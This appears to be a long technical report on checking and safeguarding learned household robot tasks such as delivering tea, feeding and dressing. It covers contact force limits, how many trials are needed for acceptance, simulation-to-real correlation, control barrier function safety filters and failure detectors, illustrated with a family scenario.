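Limits on contact speed don't prevent spills. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.6 m/s, just under the limit for an unsupported chest, and stops within 0.2 seconds. The deceleration of 3 m/s² tilts the surface of the tea by about 17 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the tea rises about 1.2 centimetres at the front edge, before any sloshing. If Ana has filled the mug to within a centimetre of the rim, some tea lands in front of the robot, where Luis might be sitting, especially if the robot stopped to avoid hitting him. Zhao and colleagues describe a medicine delivery robot, HOSPI-R, whose designers added special containers and cushioning because its contents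 could spill when it sped up or slowed down.

The contact limits also don't protect people from sharp objects, which concentrate a small force on a tiny area. An expert quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* gives the example of a robot with limited power and force that would still need guarding because it handles a knife. Ana can't put a fence around the robot while it slices bread in her kitchen.

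A robot can cause harm by delivering the wrong medicine, even if it moves perfectly. Ana might teach the robot to bring Luis the white box beside the kettle, and the robot might learn to identify the box by its position, its colour or both. If Mara puts another white box there, the robot could deliver the wrong tablets without bumping into or spilling anything. A sensible adult would read the label, but Luis might swallow whatever the robot brings him. Tau's rule against tasks involving medication avoids this hazard, but a robot that residents can teach would need some way to recognise such tasks.

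Some damage happens after the robot has acted, or in another room. A robot that has learned to fill a kettle may leave the tap running if the kettle isn't there, and one that has learned to put pans away may set one on a hob that is still on. If someone in the home has dementia, a robot that leaves the front door open after taking out the rubbish could cause more serious harm than one that bumps into someone.

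### Feeding

A feeding robot has to bring a hard object to a person's face, which industrial guidance tries to prevent. The permitted force depends heavily on the object's shape. DGUV's pressure limit for the face, measured at the chewing muscle, is 110 N/cm². If four fork tines each touch one square millimetre of skin, the total area is 0.04 cm² and the permitted force is 4.4 N, compared with 65 N for a blunt surface. For a 10 kg robot, the collision formula then gives a maximum speed of about 9 millimetres per second. This is a rough estimate because the model wasn't designed for points, and lips, gums and eyes are more delicate than the chewing muscle. But it shows why switching to a soft spoon is better than slowing down a fork.

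*Immersive participatory design of assistive robots to support older adults* (Olatunji, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Henry Evans, who has been unable to speak or move most of his body since a stroke, fed himself with a Stretch robot. An occupational therapist tried several silicone spoons, puréed the food and put a non-slip mat under the plate. Evans used a head tracker to steer the robot through a web page, and he liked being able to eat at his own pace.

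Two of the problems he ran into could be dangerous when a robot is feeding someone, because the person may need to stop the robot when they are least able to. The robot's arm blocked his view of part of the screen, including the controls, so the engineers moved the buttons to the right-hand side. Muscle spasms, which were worse in his wheelchair than in bed, also made it hard for him to use the computer.

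A learned policy would also control the pace of feeding, which creates a risk of choking. When Mara feeds Luis, she watches him swallow before she offers the next spoonful, but the recording may contain only a pause of about eight seconds. If the robot learns only the pause, it will offer more food after eight seconds even if Luis still has some in his mouth, and limits on force or speed would not prevent this.

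### Dressing

During dressing, a garment connects the robot and the person for minutes at a time. The collision model doesn't cover this, because the force comes from steady pulling rather than from the robot's speed. Suppose the arm's controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 500 N per metre, pulling the gripper towards its planned position. If a sleeve catches on Ana's thumb and holds the gripper 10 centimetres short of that position, the robot pulls with 50 N and keeps pulling. That is less than a third of the clamping limit for the lower arm, but it could still strain a stiff shoulder or pull her off balance.

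Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, looked for hazards in a two-armed robot that helps people put on a jacket, a gown or shoes. They went through the robot's program step by step and asked what would happen if it skipped an action, did something extra, acted too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They identified 105 hazards this way. In a separate analysis of what the person might do wrong, they found another 41. The more serious ones included losing balance, getting tangled in the garment, a second person getting in the way, and sudden movements by someone who was distracted or had changed their mind.

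The team's lowest category was "annoyance", for example when the robot keeps someone waiting. Repeated annoyance could distract someone or make them less willing to trust the robot. The team acknowledges that the analysis didn't cover harm to bystanders such as relatives or pets, so someone like Mara would need a separate assessment.

The team's design requirements state that a dressing robot must locate the person to within 5 millimetres, follow a limb through movements of up to 200 millimetres, and use force to detect that something has gone wrong. They give no figure for the force. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues found no safety standard with guidance for tasks in which contact is the purpose. They also warn that an emergency stop can hurt someone who is half dressed or relying on the robot for balance.

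The force on the person is hard to measure because the fabric lies between the skin and the gripper. *Vision-based vs. IMU-based upper-limb pose estimation in assisted dressing* describes earlier systems that estimated garment forces from measurements at the gripper. Bedrooms lack the specialised sensors and controlled surroundings that, according to the paper, such methods typically need.

### What teaching adds

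A manufacturer can test a robot on a fixed set of tasks with known objects, but a resident who later teaches it a new task changes its behavior after testing is over. DGUV says a program change can alter contact forces in a factory, and recommends measuring them again afterwards. It also recommends using qualified operators and keeping third parties out of the robot's area. In Ana's home, each new task is in effect a program change, but nobody measures the forces, and Luis, a third party, lives in the robot's area.

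A robot that copies the speed of a demonstration can be dangerous even if the demonstration was safe, and this danger is easy to miss. Suppose Ana demonstrates a task on camera and her hand moves at 1 m/s, which is brisk but ordinary. The specification gives a human forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. If her forearm hit Luis's chest at that speed, the collision model predicts a peak force of about 220 N, which is within the limit. If a 10 kg robot copying her movement hit him, the predicted force would be about 450 N, well over the limit.

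A new object's shape and contents affect the danger more than its weight does. If the robot picks up a 2-kilogram kettle, its permitted speed towards an unsupported chest drops only from 0.63 to 0.58 m/s. The boiling water inside is a much bigger danger, but the formula for permitted speed doesn't include it. A manufacturer's tests of a gripper with padded fingers also show little about how dangerous the same gripper is when holding scissors.

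Teaching can also make physical contact part of a robot's task. If a robot built to fetch things accidentally touches Luis's face, its software can treat the contact as a fault and move the robot away. Once Mara has taught it to wipe his mouth, the robot has to touch his face and distinguish a normal touch from a harmful one, even though her demonstrations show only normal touches.

The teacher is at risk too. While Ana guides the arm by hand, it can trap her fingers between two links or against the worktop. The motors support the arm according to the software's estimate of the load. If Ana puts a 1-kilogram jug in the gripper and the software doesn't register it, the motors provide about 10 N too little support, and the arm sinks towards whatever is below. Guiding a robot across a room also means walking while watching the gripper instead of the floor. The older teachers in Baltimore found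 moving the arm tiring even when the robot stayed in one place.

Teleoperation keeps the teacher away from the robot arm but doesn't protect the care recipient. A relative steering the robot from another town can't feel the gripper pressing on the recipient's arm unless the controller passes forces back to the relative's hand, and may not see it if a mug blocks the camera.

### The record from homes

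Henry Evans and his wife Jane had the Stretch robot for two periods of two weeks. Henry steered the robot and also recorded movements and replayed them, for example to turn on a light. This is one of the few cases of a disabled person customising a robot arm's behaviour at home. The couple rated their performance of their chosen tasks higher with the robot than before, by 68% for Henry and 48% for Jane.

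The conditions were much safer than Ana's would be. Stretch weighs 23 kg, mostly in the base, and detects contact through the current in its motors. The team limited the arm to 0.1 m/s and the base to 0.2 m/s to give the researchers time to stop the robot. An occupational therapist and a robotics engineer lived in the home throughout. Even so, the web interface often crashed, and the printed markers for helping the robot position itself were unreliable, so Henry positioned the base himself for tasks close to his body.

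Olatunji and colleagues do not report injuries or near misses. Even if there were none, 28 days in one home would provide little evidence about rare accidents. A robot with a 10% chance of injuring someone each day would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 28 days without an injury.

In the larger Hobbit trials, sixteen people aged 75 or over lived for several weeks with a wheeled robot that had an arm and moved around on its own. The researchers studied the robot's usability, its acceptance and how safe it seemed to its users. But people can feel safe with a robot that would hurt them in a situation that hasn't come up yet. The users also weren't teaching it new tasks with hot drinks or cutlery.

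## How can a taught task be checked before use?

Once Ana has finished her demonstrations, the robot has a policy that nobody has checked. The manufacturer tested the robot before she invented the tea task, so its legal conformity assessment didn't cover her mug, her side table or Luis. Ana can't check the policy by reading it. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) points out that a policy's error on its training or test data doesn't indicate whether it will succeed on a real robot. The obvious check is to let the robot try the task many times and count the failures.

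### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the robot carries the mug ten times without a failure. If it fails on a fraction p of its trips, the chance of n good trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails one time in ten still has a 35% chance of getting through ten trips, so a clean record of ten is weak evidence against it. The usual convention is to rule out only those failure rates that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

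(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The last column of the table assumes each trip takes two minutes, including refilling the mug and putting it back.

| Trips without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 2 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

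The robot may fail much less often than the bound, but the trials can't show that. Ana would need 100 hours of flawless trials to establish a failure rate below 0.1%, and even that rate might not be acceptable. If the robot does the task once a day, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. If it makes four cups a day, the chance is about 77%.

If the robot fails once, it would need 93 trips in total, with no other failures, to bring the bound back to 5%. If Ana reteaches the robot after the failure, it has a new policy, so the count restarts at zero.

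The test can be shorter if less certainty is acceptable. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies that a buyer, like Ana, can run but not inspect. It gives 90% as an example confidence level. At that level, 45 trips without a failure are enough to put an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate.

Better statistics help only a little. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound that is as tight as its guarantee allows. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. After ten trips without a failure, a random number of 0.5 lowers Ana's upper bound on the failure rate from 26% to 21%. A number above 0.95 would lower it to zero. It would be absurd to tell one family after ten trips that their robot never fails, even though the guarantee still holds on average over many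 evaluations.

Testers can also save trials by stopping early. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a test that compares two learned policies over 10 to 50 trials and stops once the evidence is clear, which reduces the number of trials by up to 32%. This could help Ana choose between two versions of the tea task, but it wouldn't measure how often the better version spills.

### When the trials don't match the home

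The formula assumes every trial is a fair sample of later use and no trial affects another. Vincent and colleagues list ordinary ways to break this assumption, such as continuing a test while the sun sets, or repeating it until enough results look good. Ana could easily make the second mistake. If her robot fails on 10% of trips and she runs a ten-trip test three times, it has a 72% chance of completing at least one test without a failure. She should decide on the number of trips before starting and count every trip.

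Trials can also be too alike. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or run without a break. If Ana runs all 59 trips on one sunny afternoon, she has tested the robot in only one kind of light.

Vincent and colleagues showed that a small change in setting can greatly change a robot's success rate. They took a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink and tested it 50 times in each of two new settings. It succeeded 38 times when no other red object was in view, and 4 times when a second red object was on the table. With 95% confidence, the success rate was at least 64% in the first setting and at least 3.5% in the second. Each bound was valid only for the setting in which the team had collected the data. If Ana had tested such a robot in a tidy kitchen and then left a red kettle on the counter, she could not have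 relied on her result.

The team expected the second red object to cause trouble, but such effects are often hard to predict. In their simulations, changing the colour of an object and the background badly impaired a policy for handling a can, while a policy for lifting a cube still worked well when the cube changed colour. Homes change in many such ways every week, and nobody will think to list most of them.

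### Failed deliveries and harmful ones

So far, any trip that didn't go as planned has counted as a failure, including harmless ones where the robot gives up and puts the mug back on the counter. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call this *safe noncompletion* in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*. They argue that a robot should keep meeting its safety requirements even when it can't finish the task. In their example, a robot that can't deliver a hot drink may still be able to steady it, set it down away from people or ask for help.

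GS and colleagues instead merge the two kinds of failure into one score, so a trial fails if the robot misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. They have a good reason, since a policy that ends every attempt immediately would have a perfect safety record but be useless. But with a merged score, Ana's robot would get the same result whether it left nine mugs on the counter or spilled nine into Luis's lap.

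It is better to record both whether the robot completes each trip and whether it does anything harmful. Suppose that in 59 trips the robot gives up on nine and never does anything harmful. It has failed at about 15% of its deliveries, which is annoying, but the upper bound on the rate of harmful trips is still 5%. The 50 completed deliveries also show that the robot doesn't avoid harm merely by refusing to try.

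The pass mark for each kind of failure should suit the robot's task. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tests robot policies in simulation and requires, among other things, a grasp success rate of at least 92%, no collisions, and drops in no more than 3% of attempts. A 3% drop rate may be fine for boxes, but a robot carrying four cups of tea a day would drop one about every eight days. The collision requirement is stricter, though the bound above still applies to a test with no collisions.

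Someone must also decide which test outcomes count as harmful when nobody gets hurt. Tsai and colleagues recommend harmless substitutes, such as water for a hot drink, and warn against treating spilled water or measured force as direct evidence about injury. They also say that if a person steps in, the tester should record a rescue, not a success. If Mara catches a tipping mug, that trip should be counted as harmful.

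Measurements reveal near misses that a simple count leaves out. A mug placed with its base two centimetres from the table's edge counts as a safe delivery, but the small margin is a reason to look more closely. Vincent and colleagues also give bounds for measured quantities, but these don't help much with rare events. With 59 trips, the simplest formula they discuss gives an upper bound on the share of trips that end closer to the edge than any chosen distance, and that bound is about 16 percentage points above the observed share.

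### Has the robot had enough demonstrations?

Some researchers have instead tried to determine whether the demonstrations leave serious doubt about what the teacher wants, which requires no physical trials. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift a patient out of bed. Before using the policy, the hospital would want a limit on how far it falls short of what the demonstrator intended.

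The difficulty is that the robot doesn't know the aim. The method therefore considers many possible aims and gives more weight to those that explain the demonstrations better. It represents each aim as a *reward function* R, which scores how good a situation is. For each sampled R, the computer calculates the shortfall

Z = V*(R) − V^π(R)

where V*(R) is the total score of the best possible policy under that aim and V^π(R) is the score of the robot's policy. The computer then sorts the shortfalls and reads off a high value, such as the one that 95% of them don't exceed, with a margin for sampling error. If this value is too high, the robot asks for another demonstration.

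Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grid worlds, simple maps in which a simulated agent moves from square to square. The limit held in 98% of cases, averaged across tests with different numbers of demonstrations. After a single demonstration, the method gave a limit on the shortfall that an older method would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee. In a driving simulation, the method ranked three policies correctly after one demonstration of safe driving. A simpler method, which compared how often each policy was in each lane or in a collision, ranked the only safe policy last, below one that tried to hit other cars.

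Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this limit into a rule for when to stop teaching. They rescaled the shortfall so that 0 means the robot does as well as the best policy and 1 means it does no better than random movement. The robot declares it has enough demonstrations when it is, for example, 95% sure its shortfall is below 0.3.

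They compared this rule with a simpler one, which stops when new demonstrations no longer change the policy. The simpler rule was less accurate, because a policy can stop changing merely when consecutive demonstrations contain much the same information, as Ana's three identical trips would.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots online. In a grid world, they needed to demonstrate the right action in only 22% of the situations, compared with 45% under the simpler rule. The differences in how much they liked the results could have been due to chance. Between 8% and 14% of their demonstrations were not the best possible. In separate simulations, the robot wrongly declared that it had enough demonstrations less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of them were flawed. This error, which matters most for safety, became more common as the teaching got worse.

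These results are encouraging for simple simulations, but the method assumes that the robot and the teacher describe the world with the same features, which would be a problem for Ana. If "mug above a lap" isn't among the robot's features, none of the sampled aims includes it, and the robot can reach full confidence that it has learned the task even though it doesn't take laps into account.

Identical demonstrations can also produce high confidence in the wrong aim. After Ana's three identical trips, the program in the earlier calculation assigned a 98.5% probability to the wrong reading, so she would have stopped teaching under a rule that requires 95% confidence. The method doesn't test the gripper either, so a robot could learn the right aim and still drop the mug.

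### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short way to test whether a robot's aims match a person's without trying the robot in every situation. The tester asks the robot a few well-chosen questions, such as which of two routes it prefers.

Suppose the robot gives each metre of travel a penalty of a and each crossing of Luis's lap a penalty of b. One route is 4 metres long and crosses his lap, and the other is 6 metres long and avoids it. The robot takes the longer route if 6a < 4a + b, that is, if b > 2a. One answer therefore shows what the robot will do in any room where avoiding his lap adds no more than 2 metres, but not what it will do if someone moves a sofa and the detour adds 3 metres.

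Brown and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a finite set of such questions can verify a robot's aims exactly. In one small grid world, two questions were enough. They also built tests for a driving simulator from a simulated person's 100 answers, and one test classified every robot correctly with six questions. In a first pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

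This check works only if the robot shares the examiner's features, as in Trinh and colleagues' method, and acts consistently on a single set of costs. A policy trained by behaviour cloning has no such costs to ask about, and a language model's correct answer about laps may not affect how the arm moves.

If the examiner can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, because the robot may act correctly in a situation once and differently the next time. Ana can only watch, but she can still borrow an idea from one of the tests that Brown and colleagues tried. It picks *critical states*, situations in which the right action is much better than the average one. For Ana, a trip whose shortest route passes over a cushion, placed where Luis's knees would be, is more informative than another trip across an empty room.

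### Simulated trials

A computer could run 2,995 trips overnight in a simulated copy of Ana's living room. Some simulators calculate the physics of each object, while learned *world models* predict what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. The simulated trips are evidence about the real robot only to the extent that simulated and real results agree. Several teams measured this agreement in 2025 and 2026.

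The reported correlations are often high. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates on three tasks, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a world model to rank eight policies, and the ranking closely matched one from real robots.

Independent comparisons have found weaker agreement between simulated and real results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action models with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. In three existing simulators, the average correlation between the simulated and real rankings of the models was 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. One simulator's ranking matched the real one perfectly when the wording of the instructions changed, but was unrelated to it when the lighting or image quality changed. Training the models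 briefly in the best simulator raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.88.

Precise tasks are harder to simulate. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for general handling tasks but fell to 0.74 when the researchers included three tasks that needed precision. One policy placed glasses on a wooden shelf 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. One cause, according to *R2S-Eval* (2026), is that a small error in an object's simulated position changes when the gripper touches it, so a movement that works in reality fails in simulation.

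Correlation is also the wrong measure for Ana, who has one policy and wants to know how often it fails. *SimFoundry* (2026) published success rates that illustrate the difference:

| Policy | Stacking dishes, real | Stacking dishes, simulated | Storing a marker, real | Storing a marker, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

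Policies that do better in reality also tend to do better in simulation, with correlations of 0.88 for the dishes and 0.92 for the marker. But anyone who relied on the exact simulated success rates would have rejected a policy that stacked the dishes every time in reality.

That error only wastes a good policy. The opposite error is more dangerous. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies scored slightly higher in a world model than on the real robot. The paper argues that this makes the simulator no less useful, since a much better policy still scores higher. That is enough for a researcher choosing between policies, but a household would get a failure rate that was too low.

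Real trials can correct such a bias. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a small number of trials both in reality and in simulation, then add the average difference (real minus simulated) to the result of a much larger simulated test. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trips. If it succeeds in 95% of the paired trials in simulation but only 85% in reality, the corrected estimate is 90 − 10 = 80%.

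With 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulations, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25% when simulated and real scores were reasonably correlated (0.59 to 0.72). In one set of conditions the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations did not reduce the number at all. A 25% reduction would cut Ana's 59 trips to about 44, but somebody would first have to build a simulation of her home.

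Large tests also need an automatic way to judge whether the robot succeeded, because they produce too many videos for people to watch. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of thirteen systems that use vision-language models to detect failures. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

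Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. Tsai and colleagues propose starting from realistic household tasks, changing the conditions step by step, and continuing from whichever changes bring the robot closer to harm. A simulated spill is worth checking even if it isn't realistic. If the robot tips the mug whenever the simulated armchair faces the window, Mara can turn the real chair the same way and test the robot with cold water.

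### A staged check for the tea task

None of these methods can certify Ana's policy, but together they suggest a sequence of checks in which early mistakes do little harm. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | Conditions | Who runs it | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | The robot shows its planned route and where it will put the mug | Ana, with Mara | Both agree with the plan in several layouts |
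| Cold water | Cushion in the empty armchair, four trips a day | Mara or a relative | 59 trips, none harmful |
| Paired tests | One change at a time | Mara, or the manufacturer by video | No change leads to a harmful trip |
| Supervised use | Luis in the chair, lukewarm tea in a lidded cup | An adult who can stop the robot | 59 trips, no harm and no rescues |
| Use alone | Still lukewarm, still lidded | Nobody | – |

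A preview takes only a few minutes and can expose a wrong goal. However, the augmented-reality preview described earlier couldn't reveal a weak grip, because it treated every grasp as successful.

The cold-water stage lasts about 15 days. The robot makes ordinary deliveries at their usual times, so the trials cover different lighting, clutter and other changes in the home, and take only a few minutes a day. Someone other than Ana, who taught the task, should record the results, because she knows what she meant and may excuse a mug put in the wrong place.

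In a *paired test*, the tester repeats a trip with just one thing changed. Tsai and colleagues propose this design because it shows whether the robot responds to the change that matters. For the tea task, the tester could:

- turn the armchair or move it to the window
- pull a soft toy the size of a cat across the robot's path
- fill the mug to just below the rim
- put the mug down with its handle on the other side
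- add a second mug of the same colour to the counter

A few repetitions of each paired test are enough to find a large effect. The ice-pouring robot failed 92% of the time when a second red object was in view, so two trials with such an object would have had a more than 99% chance of producing at least one failure. But five trials with the toy cat and no failures only put the failure rate below 45%, at 95% confidence, so passing a few paired tests doesn't prove that a policy is good.

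Some dangers appear only when conditions change together. A robot's usual way of stopping may work with a half-full mug but throw water out of a full one. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted only 5 degrees. The tester should therefore also try the full mug and the toy cat together. Ten yes-or-no changes give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all, so someone has to choose the most worrying ones. The manufacturer can choose better than Mara because it can draw on simulations and on failures in other homes.

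Supervised use adds Luis himself, who may reach for the cup early or push the arm away, as a cushion cannot. The supervisor has to stay close and pay attention through dozens of uneventful trips, which people find difficult. Software could help the supervisor notice problems. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) develops monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress without needing examples of earlier failures.

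If both 59-trip stages go well and their conditions are similar enough to combine, Ana has 118 clean trips and an upper bound of 2.5% on the rate of harmful trips. At four cups a day, that still allows one harmful trip every ten days. The check is good at catching a bad policy, but it can't show that Luis is safe alone with hot tea, so the lid stays on and the tea stays lukewarm in the last stage. These precautions make a failure less serious and take Ana a minute to arrange, while proving that failures are rare would take months.

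The result also expires. *Physical AI* notes that even a change in how often the robot updates its commands, or in how many past camera images it uses, alters the system under test. At least the following should trigger a new check:

- a new demonstration, or training on any other task that changes the same weights
- a software update, a repair, or a camera that someone has knocked out of position
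- a new mug, chair or table, or a rearranged room
- a change in Luis's health, such as a new tremor or a habit of grabbing
- any spill, collision or rescue

Some triggers call for less than another month of testing. After Mara moves the table, a preview and a few trips with cold water may be enough. After an update that replaces the policy, testing should start again from the beginning. The household may not know about an update, so the robot should suspend the task by itself until somebody has repeated the check.

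### Certifying one task or every task

A month is a long time to spend checking the tea task alone, and Ana may want to teach ten tasks. At 118 trips per task, she and Mara would have to watch 1,180 trips. Few households would do this, so most would go without the protection the check offers.

One alternative is to certify the teaching process instead of each result. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to test a policy on a sample of tasks and derive a guarantee for the next, unseen task from the same source. A manufacturer could apply similar reasoning to homes. If 59 randomly chosen households each taught a task and none of the resulting policies caused harm in a standard test, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such households would get a policy that failed the test. But this is an average across households,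 and Luis's risk could be higher if most of the others contained healthy adults. The guarantee also wouldn't apply once people started teaching tasks unlike those in the sample.

Another option is to certify limits that hold whatever the robot has learned. A safety filter usually enforces these limits by changing or blocking movements. A limit might cap the arm's speed near people or keep open containers away from laps. The manufacturer could test a limit once for each robot model, running 2,995 trials in about 100 hours, and spread the cost over every buyer. Nobody has to repeat the trials when Ana teaches a new task, as long as the limit still works with the new objects.

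Limits cover only dangers that somebody thought of and the robot can detect. A speed cap won't stop a robot from bringing the wrong tablets. Limits can also prevent useful tasks, since a robot that must never touch a face can't wipe Luis's mouth.

It makes sense to use limits for severe harms that are much the same in every home, and the household's own check for what only the household knows, such as which box holds Luis's medicine. The two also reinforce each other. If a taught policy would cause harm on 5% of trips and a limit fails to prevent it 1% of the time, harm occurs on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of trips, or about once every 500 days at four cups a day. It would be hard to demonstrate such a low rate with Ana's trials or the manufacturer's alone.

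That multiplication is valid only if the policy and the limit fail independently. If the policy moves the mug towards Luis's hand because the camera can't see it, a limit that relies on the same camera will miss the hand too, and the combined rate could be close to 5% again. A limit that detects contact through the motor current is more likely to work when the camera fails, but it responds only after the robot has touched him.

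## What can prevent harm while the robot acts?

Some safeguards depend only on how the robot is built, so they work whatever the user has taught it. Others need software to recognise a danger in time, so they can prevent more kinds of harm but also fail in more ways.

### Light, yielding hardware

A light arm that gives way on contact can't hit very hard. In the collision model for an unsupported chest, a 10 kg robot moving at 0.63 m/s produces a peak force of 280 N. Reducing the robot's effective mass to 3 kg lowers the peak to about 165 N. Padding the 10 kg robot with material as soft as the chest would lower it to about 200 N, if the padding can compress by 8 mm.

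A *back-drivable* arm has joints that turn when someone pushes on them, so Luis could push it off his wrist without finding a button. But such an arm may sink if it loses power, which is dangerous if it's holding tea. Springs or counterweights can hold it up. Brakes can too, but they make the joints rigid.

A cap on motor force limits how hard the arm can keep pressing. The robot also needs a speed limit, because the momentum of a fast arm can briefly push the force of an impact above the cap. The cap can't be very low, because lifting a 1-kilogram pan takes about 10 N. These limits don't rely on the camera or the policy, but they don't address hazards such as hot tea or a sharp knife.

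### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each movement command before it reaches the motors. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which measures the safety margin. It is positive when the robot is in a safe state, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here x is the current state, such as the positions of the arm and the person, and ḣ is how fast the margin h would change under the command. The function α is zero when h is zero and rises as h rises. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. If a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces that command with the closest one that satisfies the condition.

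Suppose the gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from Luis's hand. If d is the distance in metres, then h = d − 0.1. If the gripper approaches at speed v and the hand is still, ḣ = −v. With the simple choice α(h) = h per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ d − 0.1

| Distance to the hand | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.5 m/s |
| 40 cm | 0.3 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.1 m/s |
| 12 cm | 0.02 m/s |
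| 10 cm | 0 |

If the policy commands 0.3 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the gripper is 40 centimetres away. After that, the gripper slows continuously and never crosses the 10-centimetre line.

That guarantee holds only if the robot measures the distance correctly, follows its commands and accounts for Luis's movements. If he reaches out at 0.5 m/s when the gripper is 30 centimetres away, the condition becomes v + 0.5 ≤ 0.2, so the gripper has to retreat at 0.3 m/s or faster. If the camera and software take 0.2 seconds to register his movement, his hand covers 10 centimetres, the whole protected distance, before the filter responds. The gripper may also have no room to retreat if Ana is standing behind it. No command then satisfies every limit, so the designers must have decided in advance which limit the robot will break.

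### Filters that use meaning

The distance rule is the same whether the robot is holding a mug of tea or a dry sponge. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter whose limits depend on what the robot is holding. The system makes a labelled 3D map of the room from 50 to 200 images, then queries a language model about each object in it. The arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. While holding the cup, it must also keep it upright and approach certain objects more slowly.

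The researchers steered a real arm by hand through several scenes. When it carried a cup of water near some books, it broke at least one limit 70% of the time without a filter, 65% of the time with a filter only for collisions, and never with the full system. The same method stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove.

This approach could supply the rule about laps that Ana never thought to demonstrate. It could also help while she teaches. In a small user study, with the filter on, people steering the robot completed 132 bottle deliveries an hour and broke no limits. Without it, they completed 120 and broke a limit 5% of the time.

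However, the filter can enforce only the limits it has. On a benchmark of just over 50 limits, the language model, GPT-4o, found 99% of those it should have, but 40% of its suggestions were unnecessary. The team had adjusted the prompt until the results were good enough, so the figures may somewhat overstate its performance, though newer models may well do better. A more serious problem for Ana is that the system assumes nothing in the room moves except what the robot is carrying, but Luis moves, and his lap is there only while he sits. The system also needs to know the shape of the held object in advance.

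### Filters that learn to predict spills

Some harms are easy to recognise but hard to describe with a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter to recognise when a spill was about to become unavoidable. It uses a world model and a classifier that recognises failures in the model's predictions. The filter then estimates a value V for each situation s:

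V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

The classifier's score ℓ(s) is negative if something has spilled, and f(s, a) is the situation that follows action a. V is therefore negative if a spill has happened or no sequence of actions can prevent one. When V gets close to zero, the filter overrides the policy with the action that keeps V highest.

The team tested the filter on an arm lifting an open bag of sweets, deliberately using a policy trained on bad demonstrations. Without the filter, the arm spilled sweets in 73.4% of lifts. With it, the rate fell to 26.4%, or four lifts in 15, and three of those four spilled a single sweet. In a simulated task, the robot knocked over neighbouring blocks in 36% of attempts without the filter and 20% with it. With a competing filter on a strict setting, blocks still fell in 22% of attempts, and the robot failed to finish the task in another 70%.

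The filter worked on bags of the same sweets in other colours but failed on two kinds from another brand, whose bags were stiffer. It could also fail on a new or fuller mug in Ana's kitchen. Training also required 150 recordings of spills, which a manufacturer could collect with cold water but a household shouldn't have to. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can combine.

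### Failure detectors

A failure detector scores the robot's behaviour at each moment and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors learn from failed rollouts. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for failures by combining two other signals: how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data, and whether successive plans agree, since a failing policy often keeps changing where it plans to move the arm next.

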